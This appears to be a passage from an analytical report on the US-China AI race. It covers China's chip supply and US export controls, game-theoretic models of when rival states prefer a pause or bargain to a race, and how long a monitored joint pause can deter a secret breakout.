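China's measured lag of six or seven months fits the higher estimates of catch-up progress better. It doesn't confirm them, because those estimates are already based partly on cheap Chinese models. The fit also depends on the tenfold gap in training compute, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much each one uses.

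We can infer little from MIRI's figures about whether a follower could overtake the leader. A follower could match each capability level a year after the leader reached it, at a sixtieth of the price, and still lack the compute to set a new record.

### How much compute China has

The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had five times as many advanced AI chips as China in 2024. The flow of new chips looked about as unequal. In 2025, according to the same group, Chinese companies spent roughly a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies and paid about 1.6 times as much for the same compute. These figures mean that they bought between a sixth and a seventh as much compute.

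China can get chips by making them, smuggling them, renting them abroad or buying them under licence. Its largest producer is Huawei. Anthropic cites an outside analysis of the plans of Huawei and Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. In that analysis, Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's share could halve in this way without its production falling, if Nvidia's output doubled.

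Huawei depends on equipment that China can't yet make. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and they are subject to the controls. China also can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei's best system needs about twice as much silicon as Nvidia's to do the same work, according to the AI Futures Project, even though it used Taiwanese chips and South Korean memory.

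The 4 percent figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which would widen the gap, and the American chips that Chinese companies already use, which would narrow it, so it does not measure China's total compute as a share of America's. Anthropic mentions another study in which the United States has about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but only if Washington tightens its rules.

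Some of those American chips were smuggled. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The total must be larger than what prosecutors have found, but nobody knows by how much.

Chinese companies can often legally rent American chips in other countries. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in South East Asian data centres. American export law covers the sale of a chip, but doesn't stop a company in China from using one in Malaysia over the internet. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this loophole, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

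Licensed chip sales could give China more computing power. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and pay the American government a quarter of the revenue. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chip but far more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with export rules. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case. Nvidia was not yet counting on these sales in August, when it assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its forecast.

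### Export controls as a natural experiment

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. The effect of these restrictions on Chinese AI is hard to isolate. Researchers can't compare China with a similar country that kept its access, because there isn't one. They also can't use Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries' models to see what changed when the restrictions began, because it starts in 2023. ChatGPT appeared a month after the restrictions began and set off a surge of spending in both countries, so any before-and-after comparison would also reflect that surge.

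The restrictions also took effect unevenly. The AI Futures Project attributes DeepSeek's early success largely to chips it bought just before the controls began to limit supply. R1 is therefore weak evidence of what a company can do without American chips.

Chinese developers say the controls hurt them. Top Chinese companies name the shortage of compute as a main obstacle, and an executive at a large Chinese cloud company described the effect of supplying restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said the gap with the United States may be widening. Executives who want more chips have a reason to exaggerate the shortage, but they also have a reason to play it down to reassure investors. Anthropic argues that a shortage of compute also slows the search for better methods, because researchers must run experiments to find them.

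The price difference gives a rough estimate of how much the controls slow Chinese companies. If these companies could buy compute without paying 60 percent extra, the same money would get them 1.6 times as much. If returns diminish as Gan assumes, their own research would be about 26 percent faster. In the earlier example, that would shorten China's catch-up time from 12 months to about ten and a half. The true effect is probably larger, because companies that could buy the best chips freely would also spend more on them. But the controls can't explain the whole compute gap, because American companies have far more money.

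The political economist Hao Chen thinks the controls have worked in the short run but may backfire later. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, he agrees that they slowed China's leading model developers but argues that they also convinced Chinese companies to build their own complete set of technology. Domestic suppliers' share of China's AI chip market rose from less than 10 percent before the controls to nearly 50 percent three years later. Chen worries that Huawei and DeepSeek will export their products together to poorer countries, at America's expense.

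Chinese chipmakers can gain domestic market share without making more chips. If they sold ten chips and foreign companies sold ninety, and foreign sales then fell to ten, the Chinese share would rise from 10 to 50 percent with no increase in Chinese output. Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's, which suggests that part of the increase in share came from falling foreign sales. Beijing had also been funding a domestic chip industry since well before 2022, so the controls don't explain all of its growth.

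A shortage of chips may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. Epoch AI notes that a company with few chips has more reason to try risky ideas for saving compute, while one with a giant training run has more to lose if an experiment fails. DeepSeek's techniques fit this account. But efficient methods spread, and an American company that adopts them can apply them to ten times as many chips.

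A small gap between the two countries' best models doesn't by itself show how much the chip controls slowed China. The controls may have leaked so badly that China had enough chips. They may also have slowed Chinese research severely while distillation and published methods made up most of the loss, or Chinese researchers may have learned to do more with fewer chips. Without the controls, China might have drawn level or gone ahead.

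DeepSeek V4 came out three and a half years after the controls began, so it should be useful evidence, but observers disagree about what hardware it was trained on. Chen says that DeepSeek did not train it on Nvidia hardware. Anthropic cites American officials and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. V4 is evidence of substitution if Chen is right, and of smuggling or some other leak if Anthropic is right.

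The next two years should be more informative. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, and if compute is what limits China, its lag should grow once those centres are in use. If the lag stayed at six months while the compute gap doubled, that would suggest chips matter less than supporters of controls believe, at least for matching old capabilities. A chip shortage may also limit how widely a country can use a model that scores well on benchmarks, because serving hundreds of millions of users takes much more compute than answering a few thousand test questions.

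### Whether adoption matters more than the frontier

Ding doubts that a lag of a few months at the frontier matters much. He argues that power comes from using a technology throughout a country's economy and armed forces. He calls this diffusion, but this section calls it adoption to distinguish it from the spread of technology between countries.

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* examined more than ten technologies with many uses, such as electricity, and found that they took decades to spread. Electricity changed armed forces slowly, and mostly through communications, transport and supply rather than new weapons. Ding sees early signs of the same problem with AI. When OpenAI built a software product without people writing any of the code, the three engineers on the project had to reorganise their jobs around supervising the AI, and for a while they spent their Fridays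 cleaning up its bad output. A whole economy would take far longer to adjust.

He also thinks China is bad at adoption. It has strong cloud computing companies, for instance, but its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. Chen agrees that adoption is decisive but expects China to do well, because local governments, state investors and manufacturers push AI into factories.

The surveys that CSIS collected don't settle it:

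| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS, July 2024) | 83% | 65% |
| AI use (McKinsey, March 2025, Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Working-age people using AI (Microsoft, November 2025) | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |

China's lead in robots is large, but most factory robots do fixed tasks and don't need a frontier model. The surveys measure whether people use AI at all, so an employee who occasionally asks a chatbot for help counts the same as a company that has rebuilt its work around AI.

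If Ding is right about the timescale, the case for export controls is weaker. A head start of a year or two would matter little over several decades, and China would have time to build the chip industry that the controls encourage it to build. Ding notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, and that the company's newer paper gives a later date of 2028.

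A reader of Ding's newsletter replied that Ding doesn't take seriously the chance of enormous improvements in a short time. Electricity could not help invent a better form of electricity or reorganise the factories that used it. AI might do some of that work, which would make past technologies a poor guide. Anthropic ranks model capability above adoption because better models also attract more users. But it concedes that a country with slightly worse AI could come out ahead by using it faster and more widely.

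Anthropic also claims that armed forces can put a new AI capability into the field within weeks. Ding objects that Anthropic's evidence is a discussion of drone development in Ukraine, which is much narrower than reforming a whole military. His objection is convincing for logistics or economic growth, where millions of people have to change how they work, but less convincing for tasks that a small group can do alone. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. An intelligence agency could look for the same flaws to attack, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training. In those cases, a six-month lead could matter long before the rest of the economy had adapted.

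## At what gap rivals prefer a deal to a race

If China lags by about half a year, the United States has room to slow down, but also a good chance of winning if it doesn't. China might accept second place, or it might cut corners to catch up. Game theorists have modelled races for dangerous technologies to see which gaps encourage restraint. Their answers seem to conflict, partly because in some models rivals have no agreement and each chooses how careful to be, while in others they can pause together or strike a bargain. A wide gap often makes rivals more careful when they have no agreement, but it can also leave one of them with little reason to sign a deal.

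### Caution without an agreement

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's safety level.

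A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its hostility if a rival's AI works. At a hostility of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses

safety = gap ÷ hostility (but never more than 1)

Suppose hostility is 0.8 and the gap is 0.2. The leader's safety is then 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. To win, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.05, which would also give it about 0.05, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5 instead, the follower would overtake it, because it could win with a safety of just under 0.3 and get about three times as much as by losing.

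In this model, a wide gap favours caution because the leader can give up some of its lead to take precautions. With a gap of 0.6, it can raise its safety to 0.75 and still win. With a gap of 0.8 or more, it can be completely safe and still win.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowing more can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with a hostility of 1 and capabilities that range from 0 to 2, the risk of disaster is 42 percent if both capabilities are public, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and zero if neither team knows even its own. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from teams that discover they are close. When they are private, it comes from weak teams, since a strong team expects to win even if it is careful.

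The best performer always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their two states have the same choices and payoffs, but a state's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

Here the lead is in performance, meaning capability minus safety, and m measures how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6 and nearly 100 percent if m is 30. Races with a high m are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is tempting only if it changes who wins.

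Luck also changes how information affects safety. In one of the paper's examples, with a hostility of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. If a small lead has little effect on the outcome, close rivals have little to gain from recklessness, and distant rivals who know the gap compete less.

The United States and China are somewhere between these cases. Public test scores show the gap between released models, but each side can only guess how capable the other's unreleased models are. A wrong guess can start a race, as in the 1950s, when the United States built missiles quickly because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead.

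### The follower that gambles

A follower might also deploy a technology before it knows how to make it safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. Knowledge has three levels, and in each period each state has some chance of moving up a level. It then decides whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use. The most powerful version it can build carries a high risk of disaster, and a weaker one carries a lower risk. At the top level of knowledge, deployment is safe.

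The winner gets 0, the loser gets minus its hostility, and both get −1 in a disaster. Hostility is always below 1, so both would rather lose than suffer a disaster. What matters is the product

hostility × low-tech performance

Low-tech performance is the chance that an attempt with the less advanced technology ends the race, in either victory or disaster. If the product is very low, the safest equilibrium carries no risk. In a middle range, the follower waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. Above a threshold, the follower gambles while behind, and the race becomes safer if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance with less risk.

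A simplified case explains why the two quantities are multiplied. Suppose the follower will certainly lose if it waits, but can make one attempt with a 3 percent chance of victory and an 11 percent chance of disaster. Low-tech performance is then 14 percent. The attempt is worthwhile if hostility × 0.14 is greater than 0.11:

| Hostility | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from gambling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
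| 0.7 | −0.70 | −0.71 | Wait |
| 0.9 | −0.90 | −0.88 | Gamble |

At a hostility of 0.9, the follower accepts an 11 percent chance of disaster for a 3 percent chance of winning, since it considers losing almost as bad as a disaster. A follower with no real chance of winning would give up, so when hostility is high, the danger comes from a follower that is behind but still capable enough to have a chance of winning.

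Safer technology can make disaster more likely by weakening the states' reason to hold back. In one of the draft's examples, with a hostility of 0.3 and one state behind, both states can hold back if deploying their most powerful version of the technology carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both always deploy it. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the risk substantially.

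### Whether both would pause

A small gap makes an uncontrolled race dangerous, but it can also make both sides want to end it. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) compares AI competition to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might as well run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to call off the race.

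The size of the lead matters because it changes the chance of losing. If being dominated is four times as bad as dominating is good, and a truce is worth zero, a country should race only if its chance of winning is above 80 percent. A country far ahead might have that high a chance, but neither of two equal rivals would, so both would prefer a truce. This doesn't explain why either would keep to it.

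Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, ask when keeping to it would be in each country's own interest. Two countries each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. If the country that gets there first has raced, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its system. If it has paused, there is none. Four quantities determine the choice:

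- The gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where second place is as good as first, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be for both countries, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.
- Uncertainty, σ (sigma), is how far luck can overcome the gap.

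A country gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely and −C in a catastrophe. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap/σ)). If only one races, it gains 0.15 on the other, because precautions slow development. A country will keep to a pause that its rival is keeping if

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1

Racing helps a country by taking victories away from its rival, so the country more likely to lose has more to gain. The follower therefore has the higher threshold, and a joint pause depends on it. A different threshold applies if the rival is already racing:

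C ≥ (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1

In both formulas, the rival's chance of winning is its chance if both countries make the same choice. The table uses W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the values in the paper's main example:

| Gap | Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | C at which the follower keeps a joint pause | C at which the leader pauses alone | Stable outcome if C = 2 |
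|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | Both pause, or both race |
| 0.1 | 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 | Both race |
| 0.2 | 88% | 3.6 | 1.4 | Leader pauses, follower races |

Suppose C = 2 and there is no gap. If both countries pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, so pausing is worth 0.50. A country that raced alone would win 82 percent of the time, but some of those victories would end in catastrophe, so their average value would be 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55. Racing alone is therefore worth 0.82 × 0.55 = 0.45, which is less than pausing, so neither country breaks the pause.

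With a gap of 0.1, the follower would win 27 percent of the time in a joint pause, for a payoff of 0.27. If it raced while the leader paused, its chance of winning would rise to 62 percent and its payoff to 0.34, so it races. The leader would then get 0.19 by pausing and 0.32 by racing, so it races too, which leaves the follower with −0.07. Both do worse than in a joint pause, which would have given the leader 0.73.

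These results qualify the paper's claim that racing is hardest to avoid when the countries are nearly level. If C is 2, a joint pause is stable up to a gap of about 0.03. Between 0.03 and 0.17, both race. Above 0.17, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers to pause even though the follower is racing. But a pause between equals requires trust, because each would race if it expected the other to.

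When the catastrophe would be worse, a gap can help bring about a pause. If C is 5, the follower keeps to a joint pause whatever the gap, but with no gap both could still end up racing because neither trusts the other. A gap of 0.1, which ruins a pause when C is 2, now guarantees one, because the leader would pause even if the follower raced, and the follower would then pause as well.

The follower's threshold also depends on the value of second place and on luck. At a gap of 0.1, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the threshold from 2.8 to 1.7, so the follower would keep to the pause at C = 2. Doubling σ reduces the threshold to 1.2.

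Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived value of C is rising, which would make a pause easier to agree on. They cite an open letter of March 2023 with over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity, and a declaration on AI risks by 28 countries later that year. But the result depends on how much worse each government thinks a catastrophe would be than losing the race, and this evidence of concern doesn't measure that.

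The model's pause is also unusual because one country always wins eventually, even if both pause, so the follower knows that it will probably lose. A moratorium that stopped both countries indefinitely, or shared the benefits, would give the follower more reason to keep pausing. σ doesn't capture the chance that nobody can build superintelligence, although the paper describes it that way.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing companies, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each player can move at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed as it goes, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed within that range. Both players face a risk of disaster whenever the more capable one's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. Each player's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

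In a strategy called pacing, the follower races until it draws level with the leader. The leader gets some distance ahead of safety, then waits for either safety or its rival to catch up. Once the two are level, they can advance together, only as fast as safety does. The leader may therefore hold back while it is still ahead, but joint restraint begins only once the gap has closed.

Two level players do better by pacing together than by racing together if the risk of disaster per year is at least

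(1 − speed of safety) × (yearly profit growth if both race)

For example, suppose racing would make profits grow by 10 percent a year and safety moves at 40 percent of full speed. Pacing then gives 4 percent growth, 6 percentage points less than racing, so racing is better only if the yearly risk is below 6 percent. Even above that threshold, each player may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that low risk leads to racing, intermediate risk allows either outcome and high risk rules out always racing.

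### Buying the follower's restraint

A leader might offer the follower technology in exchange for staying out of the race, much as countries receive civilian nuclear help for giving up nuclear weapons. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such an offer. The gap is how many discoveries ahead the leader is. In each period, both states choose whether to do research, which has a fixed cost and may lead to a discovery or cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, which benefits the state that reaches it first and does lasting harm to the other.

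Under the proposed bargain, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to racing. The follower gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first.

A distant follower with almost no chance of winning would continue research only for the benefits of ordinary discoveries along the way. In one of the paper's examples, each discovery has a total benefit of 0.9 per period, and the follower gets half of that if the leader has already made the same discovery. Future benefits lose 5 percent of their value each period, so such a discovery is worth about 8.6 to the follower, and a 40 percent chance of making one is worth about 3.4. Research costs 1, plus 0.25 for the risk of an accident, so the follower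 would continue. It would stop only if the total benefit of each discovery were below about 0.33 per period.

The bargain is therefore most useful where near-term benefits are too large for the follower to give up on its own. In the same example, it works at only one gap:

| Gap in discoveries | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Accepts the bargain |
| 2 | Accepts | Accepts |
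| 3 or more | Accepts | Prefers not to share |

At a gap of 1, the follower has a good chance of overtaking. At a gap of 3, the leader is so likely to win that it sees no reason to make concessions. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

Higher stakes can make a bargain easier. In the example, the loser of the race suffers a loss of 4 per period. If that loss were only 1, the follower would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would refuse it at every gap because it would have too little to fear from a race.

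This offer would be harder to make in AI, because a leader can trade only what it can withhold. China already learns a lot from American models through published methods and distillation, without promising anything in return. Better security would make American technology a more valuable bargaining chip by reducing leaks.

### When a shift in power blocks a deal

The leader could also pay the follower money to stay out of the race, but Stafford and Trager show how that arrangement can collapse. While the follower stays out, the gap grows, until the leader has so little to fear from a new race that it stops paying. The follower expects this and will start racing shortly before the payments end. The leader expects that in turn and will stop paying even earlier, and so on back to the first payment. Sharing technology avoids the problem if it keeps the gap constant, because the follower can still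 threaten to return to the race.

The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell call this a commitment problem. Two countries may both prefer an agreement to a conflict and have all the relevant information, yet fail to agree because one of them is about to become more powerful and can't guarantee that it won't demand better terms later.

Suppose two countries can divide benefits worth 100 a decade for the next five decades. If they fight now, they waste 10 a decade and each gets 45 a decade, or 225 in total. Splitting the benefits equally without fighting would give each 250, so both would gain from peace.

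Now suppose AI will make the leader much stronger after the first decade. From then on, the leader could get 90 a decade by fighting and leave the follower with 5, so it would never concede more than 10 a decade. Even if the leader gave the follower all 100 in the first decade, the follower could expect at most 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. That is less than the 225 it gets by fighting now, so it fights.

A smaller shift would leave room for a deal. If the leader would still concede 40 per decade in later decades, the follower could get up to 260 from peace. In this example, a deal is possible if the follower's later share is at least about 31.

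In AI, "fighting now" could mean war, sabotage or an all-out race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Fearon's point that a rival may attack to stop a technology from shifting the balance of power. Goldstein and Salib warn that a country might start a war because it expects its rival to leap ahead.

The problem is more serious if leads tend to grow. If diffusion keeps the follower a few months behind, its bargaining position may change little. But if a lead helps the leader pull further ahead, as in Sytsma's cases of decisive economic advantage, the follower has good reason to act early. A wide but stable gap could therefore be easier to negotiate over than a narrow one that is about to widen.

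A deal might survive if it prevented the shift. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory, with profits and control split equally. Both countries would get the best AI at the same time. The joint laboratory would have to stay ahead of all others, or one country could gain an advantage elsewhere. The leading country would also have to give up its lead, which it has more reason to do when the lead is small.

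### Deterrence by sabotage

A follower could keep some bargaining power by threatening to damage the leader's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals could sabotage its AI projects by means ranging from cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project has also outlined how such threats might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

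The threat addresses the commitment problem directly. In the five-decade example, the follower gets little later because it can no longer hurt the leader. If it could still disable the leader's data centres, the leader would have to keep offering it a reasonable share.

One objection is that the follower's threat of sabotage may not be credible. Suppose sabotage has a 50 percent chance of sparing the follower a loss of 1, and a war would mean a loss of 4. Sabotage is worth the risk only if the chance that it leads to war is below 12.5 percent. A leader that thinks the chance is higher may carry on, expecting the follower to back down.

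The follower must also recognise a bid for dominance in time. It can see a large new data centre but not a better algorithm, and a normal training run may look much like a dangerous one. Waiting for proof may leave it too late to act, but acting on suspicion may mean attacking a project that posed no threat. Inspections would help, but they would also reveal what to attack. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security.

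Sabotage may also delay the leader only briefly. In the earlier example with a 12-month catch-up time, stopping the leader for six months would let the follower close about 69 percent of the gap. That might be enough if the gap was already narrow. A leader with copies of its models and spare data centres could recover much sooner, and the follower would have to attack again. The leader would also have good reason to hide its projects, spread them out or strike first at the follower's means of attack.

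The threat is therefore most useful when one successful attack would restore the balance. It is least useful against a leader that is already far ahead, which is a serious weakness in a plan to stop a runaway leader. The threat might still discourage a country from starting to pull away if both sides knew in advance which actions would provoke an attack.

### Why the models disagree

The models favour different gaps because they make different assumptions about what the rivals want, fear and know:

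| Model | Gap that favours restraint | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Wide, if both know it | The leader can afford precautions |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Wide, if both know it | Distant rivals compete less |
| Stafford and colleagues | Wide at moderate hostility; narrow at high hostility if the follower is capable | A hostile, capable follower gambles when it is behind |
| Goldstein and Salib | Narrow | Both have a real chance of losing |
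| Roussel and colleagues | Narrow if catastrophe is moderately costly; wide if it is very costly | The follower breaks a pause that it expects to lose |
| Fudenberg and Koh | None, for joint restraint | The follower races until it is level |
| Stafford and Trager | Wide if near-term benefits are small; sometimes a middle range if they are larger | Both must prefer the bargain to a race |

These models often use one number to set both hostility and the value of second place. Armstrong and his co-authors give the loser 1 minus hostility, and Roussel's team give it 1 minus W. In practice the two can differ. A government might dislike its rival intensely and still do well in second place, because it could copy the winner's technology within a few months and trade with the winner. Another might be on good terms with the winner and still lose its industries. Second place is worth more when technology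 spreads, so measures that block the spread protect the leader's advantage but could make the follower more desperate.

All the formal models treat a disaster as harming both sides. Armstrong and his co-authors assume a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory, while Roussel's team allow it to be many times worse, which largely explains why a gap can have opposite effects in their model. If Washington and Beijing disagree about the danger, the less worried side may break a pause that would have held if both had been equally afraid.

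Knowing the size of the gap may lead rivals to compete less if it is wide, or to panic if it is narrow. But an agreement depends on each side knowing what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain the longer a player can hide its progress before deployment. Gan adds that closer rivals have less time to respond to cheating, so an agreement may be hardest to police at the gap where both sides most want one.

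None of these gaps is measured in months. In Roussel's example, a gap of 0.1 means a 73 percent chance of winning, but a lag of half a year could mean a higher or lower chance. Half a year would be a large lead if superintelligence were a year away, but if it were ten years away, the leader could change several times first. So two governments could agree on the lag but disagree about whether the leader has nearly won, and therefore about what to offer the follower to stop.

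## How long an agreement can hold once it is signed

An agreement that suits two governments when they sign it can stop suiting them later, even if neither cheats and the gap between them never changes. In Gan's main example, a joint pause reaches that point after about 19 months. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the later one of them began to advance in secret, the faster it would progress and the less time its rival would have to find out and respond.

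### What the leader can achieve alone

Gan combines the growth model described earlier with a risk model, in which a catastrophe means a disastrous failure of AI or a loss of control over it. Running a powerful system carries some risk every month. Training a stronger one adds more, because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave. Safety research lowers both risks, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the risk at every later level of capability by almost two thirds.

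A leader at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe during the 18 months it takes to climb the capability scale, and most of the danger comes in the last three months. If the follower races too, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 80 percent. Pausing while safety research continues lowers it a great deal:

| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
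| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |
| Both pause for 48 months | 1.5% |

For the first 12 months, a pause by the leader alone is almost as good as a joint one. After that, the follower overtakes the leader, so only a joint pause can last long enough to bring the risk down to a few percent.

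These figures assume that the first country to reach the top of the scale ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower also reaches the top, a 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79 percent.

Some domestic safety rules raise the total risk if the rival keeps racing. Under the AI Futures Project's preferred rule for American companies, independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would cap it. In Gan's model, a monthly cap lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the total risk from 80 to 97 percent if the follower races. Restricting companies to older models for AI research raises the total to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the top of the scale, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous levels with less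 safety knowledge.

The rule described earlier, which leaves companies 5 percent of their compute for capability research, spreads the delay more evenly and reduces the total risk to 41 percent. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when the danger is greatest and smarter AI can help with safety research. That plan works much better if the rival slows down too.

### What keeps both countries in a pause

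In Gan's payoff table, each government gets 2.5 from a joint pause and 1.0 from a race, but a government that advances alone gets 3.2 and leaves the other with 0.6. To remove the temptation to advance alone, Gan adds jointly funded inspectors and lets a government restart its own programme if they catch the other cheating.

A secret advance of this kind is a breakout. The time a country has to discover and answer it, before it loses its position, is the response window. Suppose that inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of m times a month and that the window is w months long. The chance that they find nothing in time is e^(−mw). If they do find it in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating is therefore worth

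1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw)

Keeping to the pause is worth 2.5, so monitoring deters a breakout if

m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes.

Monitoring must also be cheap enough for both governments to accept. Gan sets its cost to each of them at 27 × m. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the money saved on development. Neither government will pay more than that, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least

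0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so what Gan calls the critical window is 12 months, and the agreement passes. The monitoring it needs would take 31 months on average to expose a breakout, which gives it a 32 percent chance of exposing one within those 12 months. That chance is enough to deter cheating, because a cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it.

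A government might not accept a 68 percent chance that a breakout attempt by its rival would succeed. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring and cost each side 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

Deterrence also depends on whether the other country would restart. In the example it would, because restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth only 0.6. But even good monitoring doesn't guarantee cooperation, because both countries will still advance if each expects the other to cheat.

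### Why time runs out

During the pause, neither country's best AI improves, so an observer who compares the two sees the same gap every month. Their compute, however, keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that starts cheating after a year does its own research twice as fast as it could have at the beginning. It therefore needs less time to reach the leader's level:

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Discovery rate needed (m) | Payoff to each after paying for monitoring |
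|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18, monitoring uses up nearly all the gain from cooperating. The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on each government would rather race than accept the monitoring needed to deter a breakout. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but the pause would be worth only 0.70 to each side, compared with 1.0 for a race.

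A fixed deadline for detecting cheating can therefore become useless during the pause. Inspectors who always uncover a breakout within ten months are fast enough at the start but too slow by month 12, when the follower could catch up in 8.6 months. Gan suggests shortening the deadline over time or setting an earlier date for both sides to restart.

### What moves the date

The table shows how long the agreement holds when one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

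| Change | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The response takes one month | 14.8 |
| The response takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 55 percent of control after a race, instead of half | 10.8 |

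The first change has an even larger effect than the table shows. The pause is due to end after 36 months, so a breakout begun at month 31.8 or later could not succeed before the scheduled restart.

Delay shortens the time an agreement can hold, because part of the window for responding to a breakout has passed before the other country acts. A leader that needs two months to restart training must discover the breakout two months sooner than one that can restart immediately.

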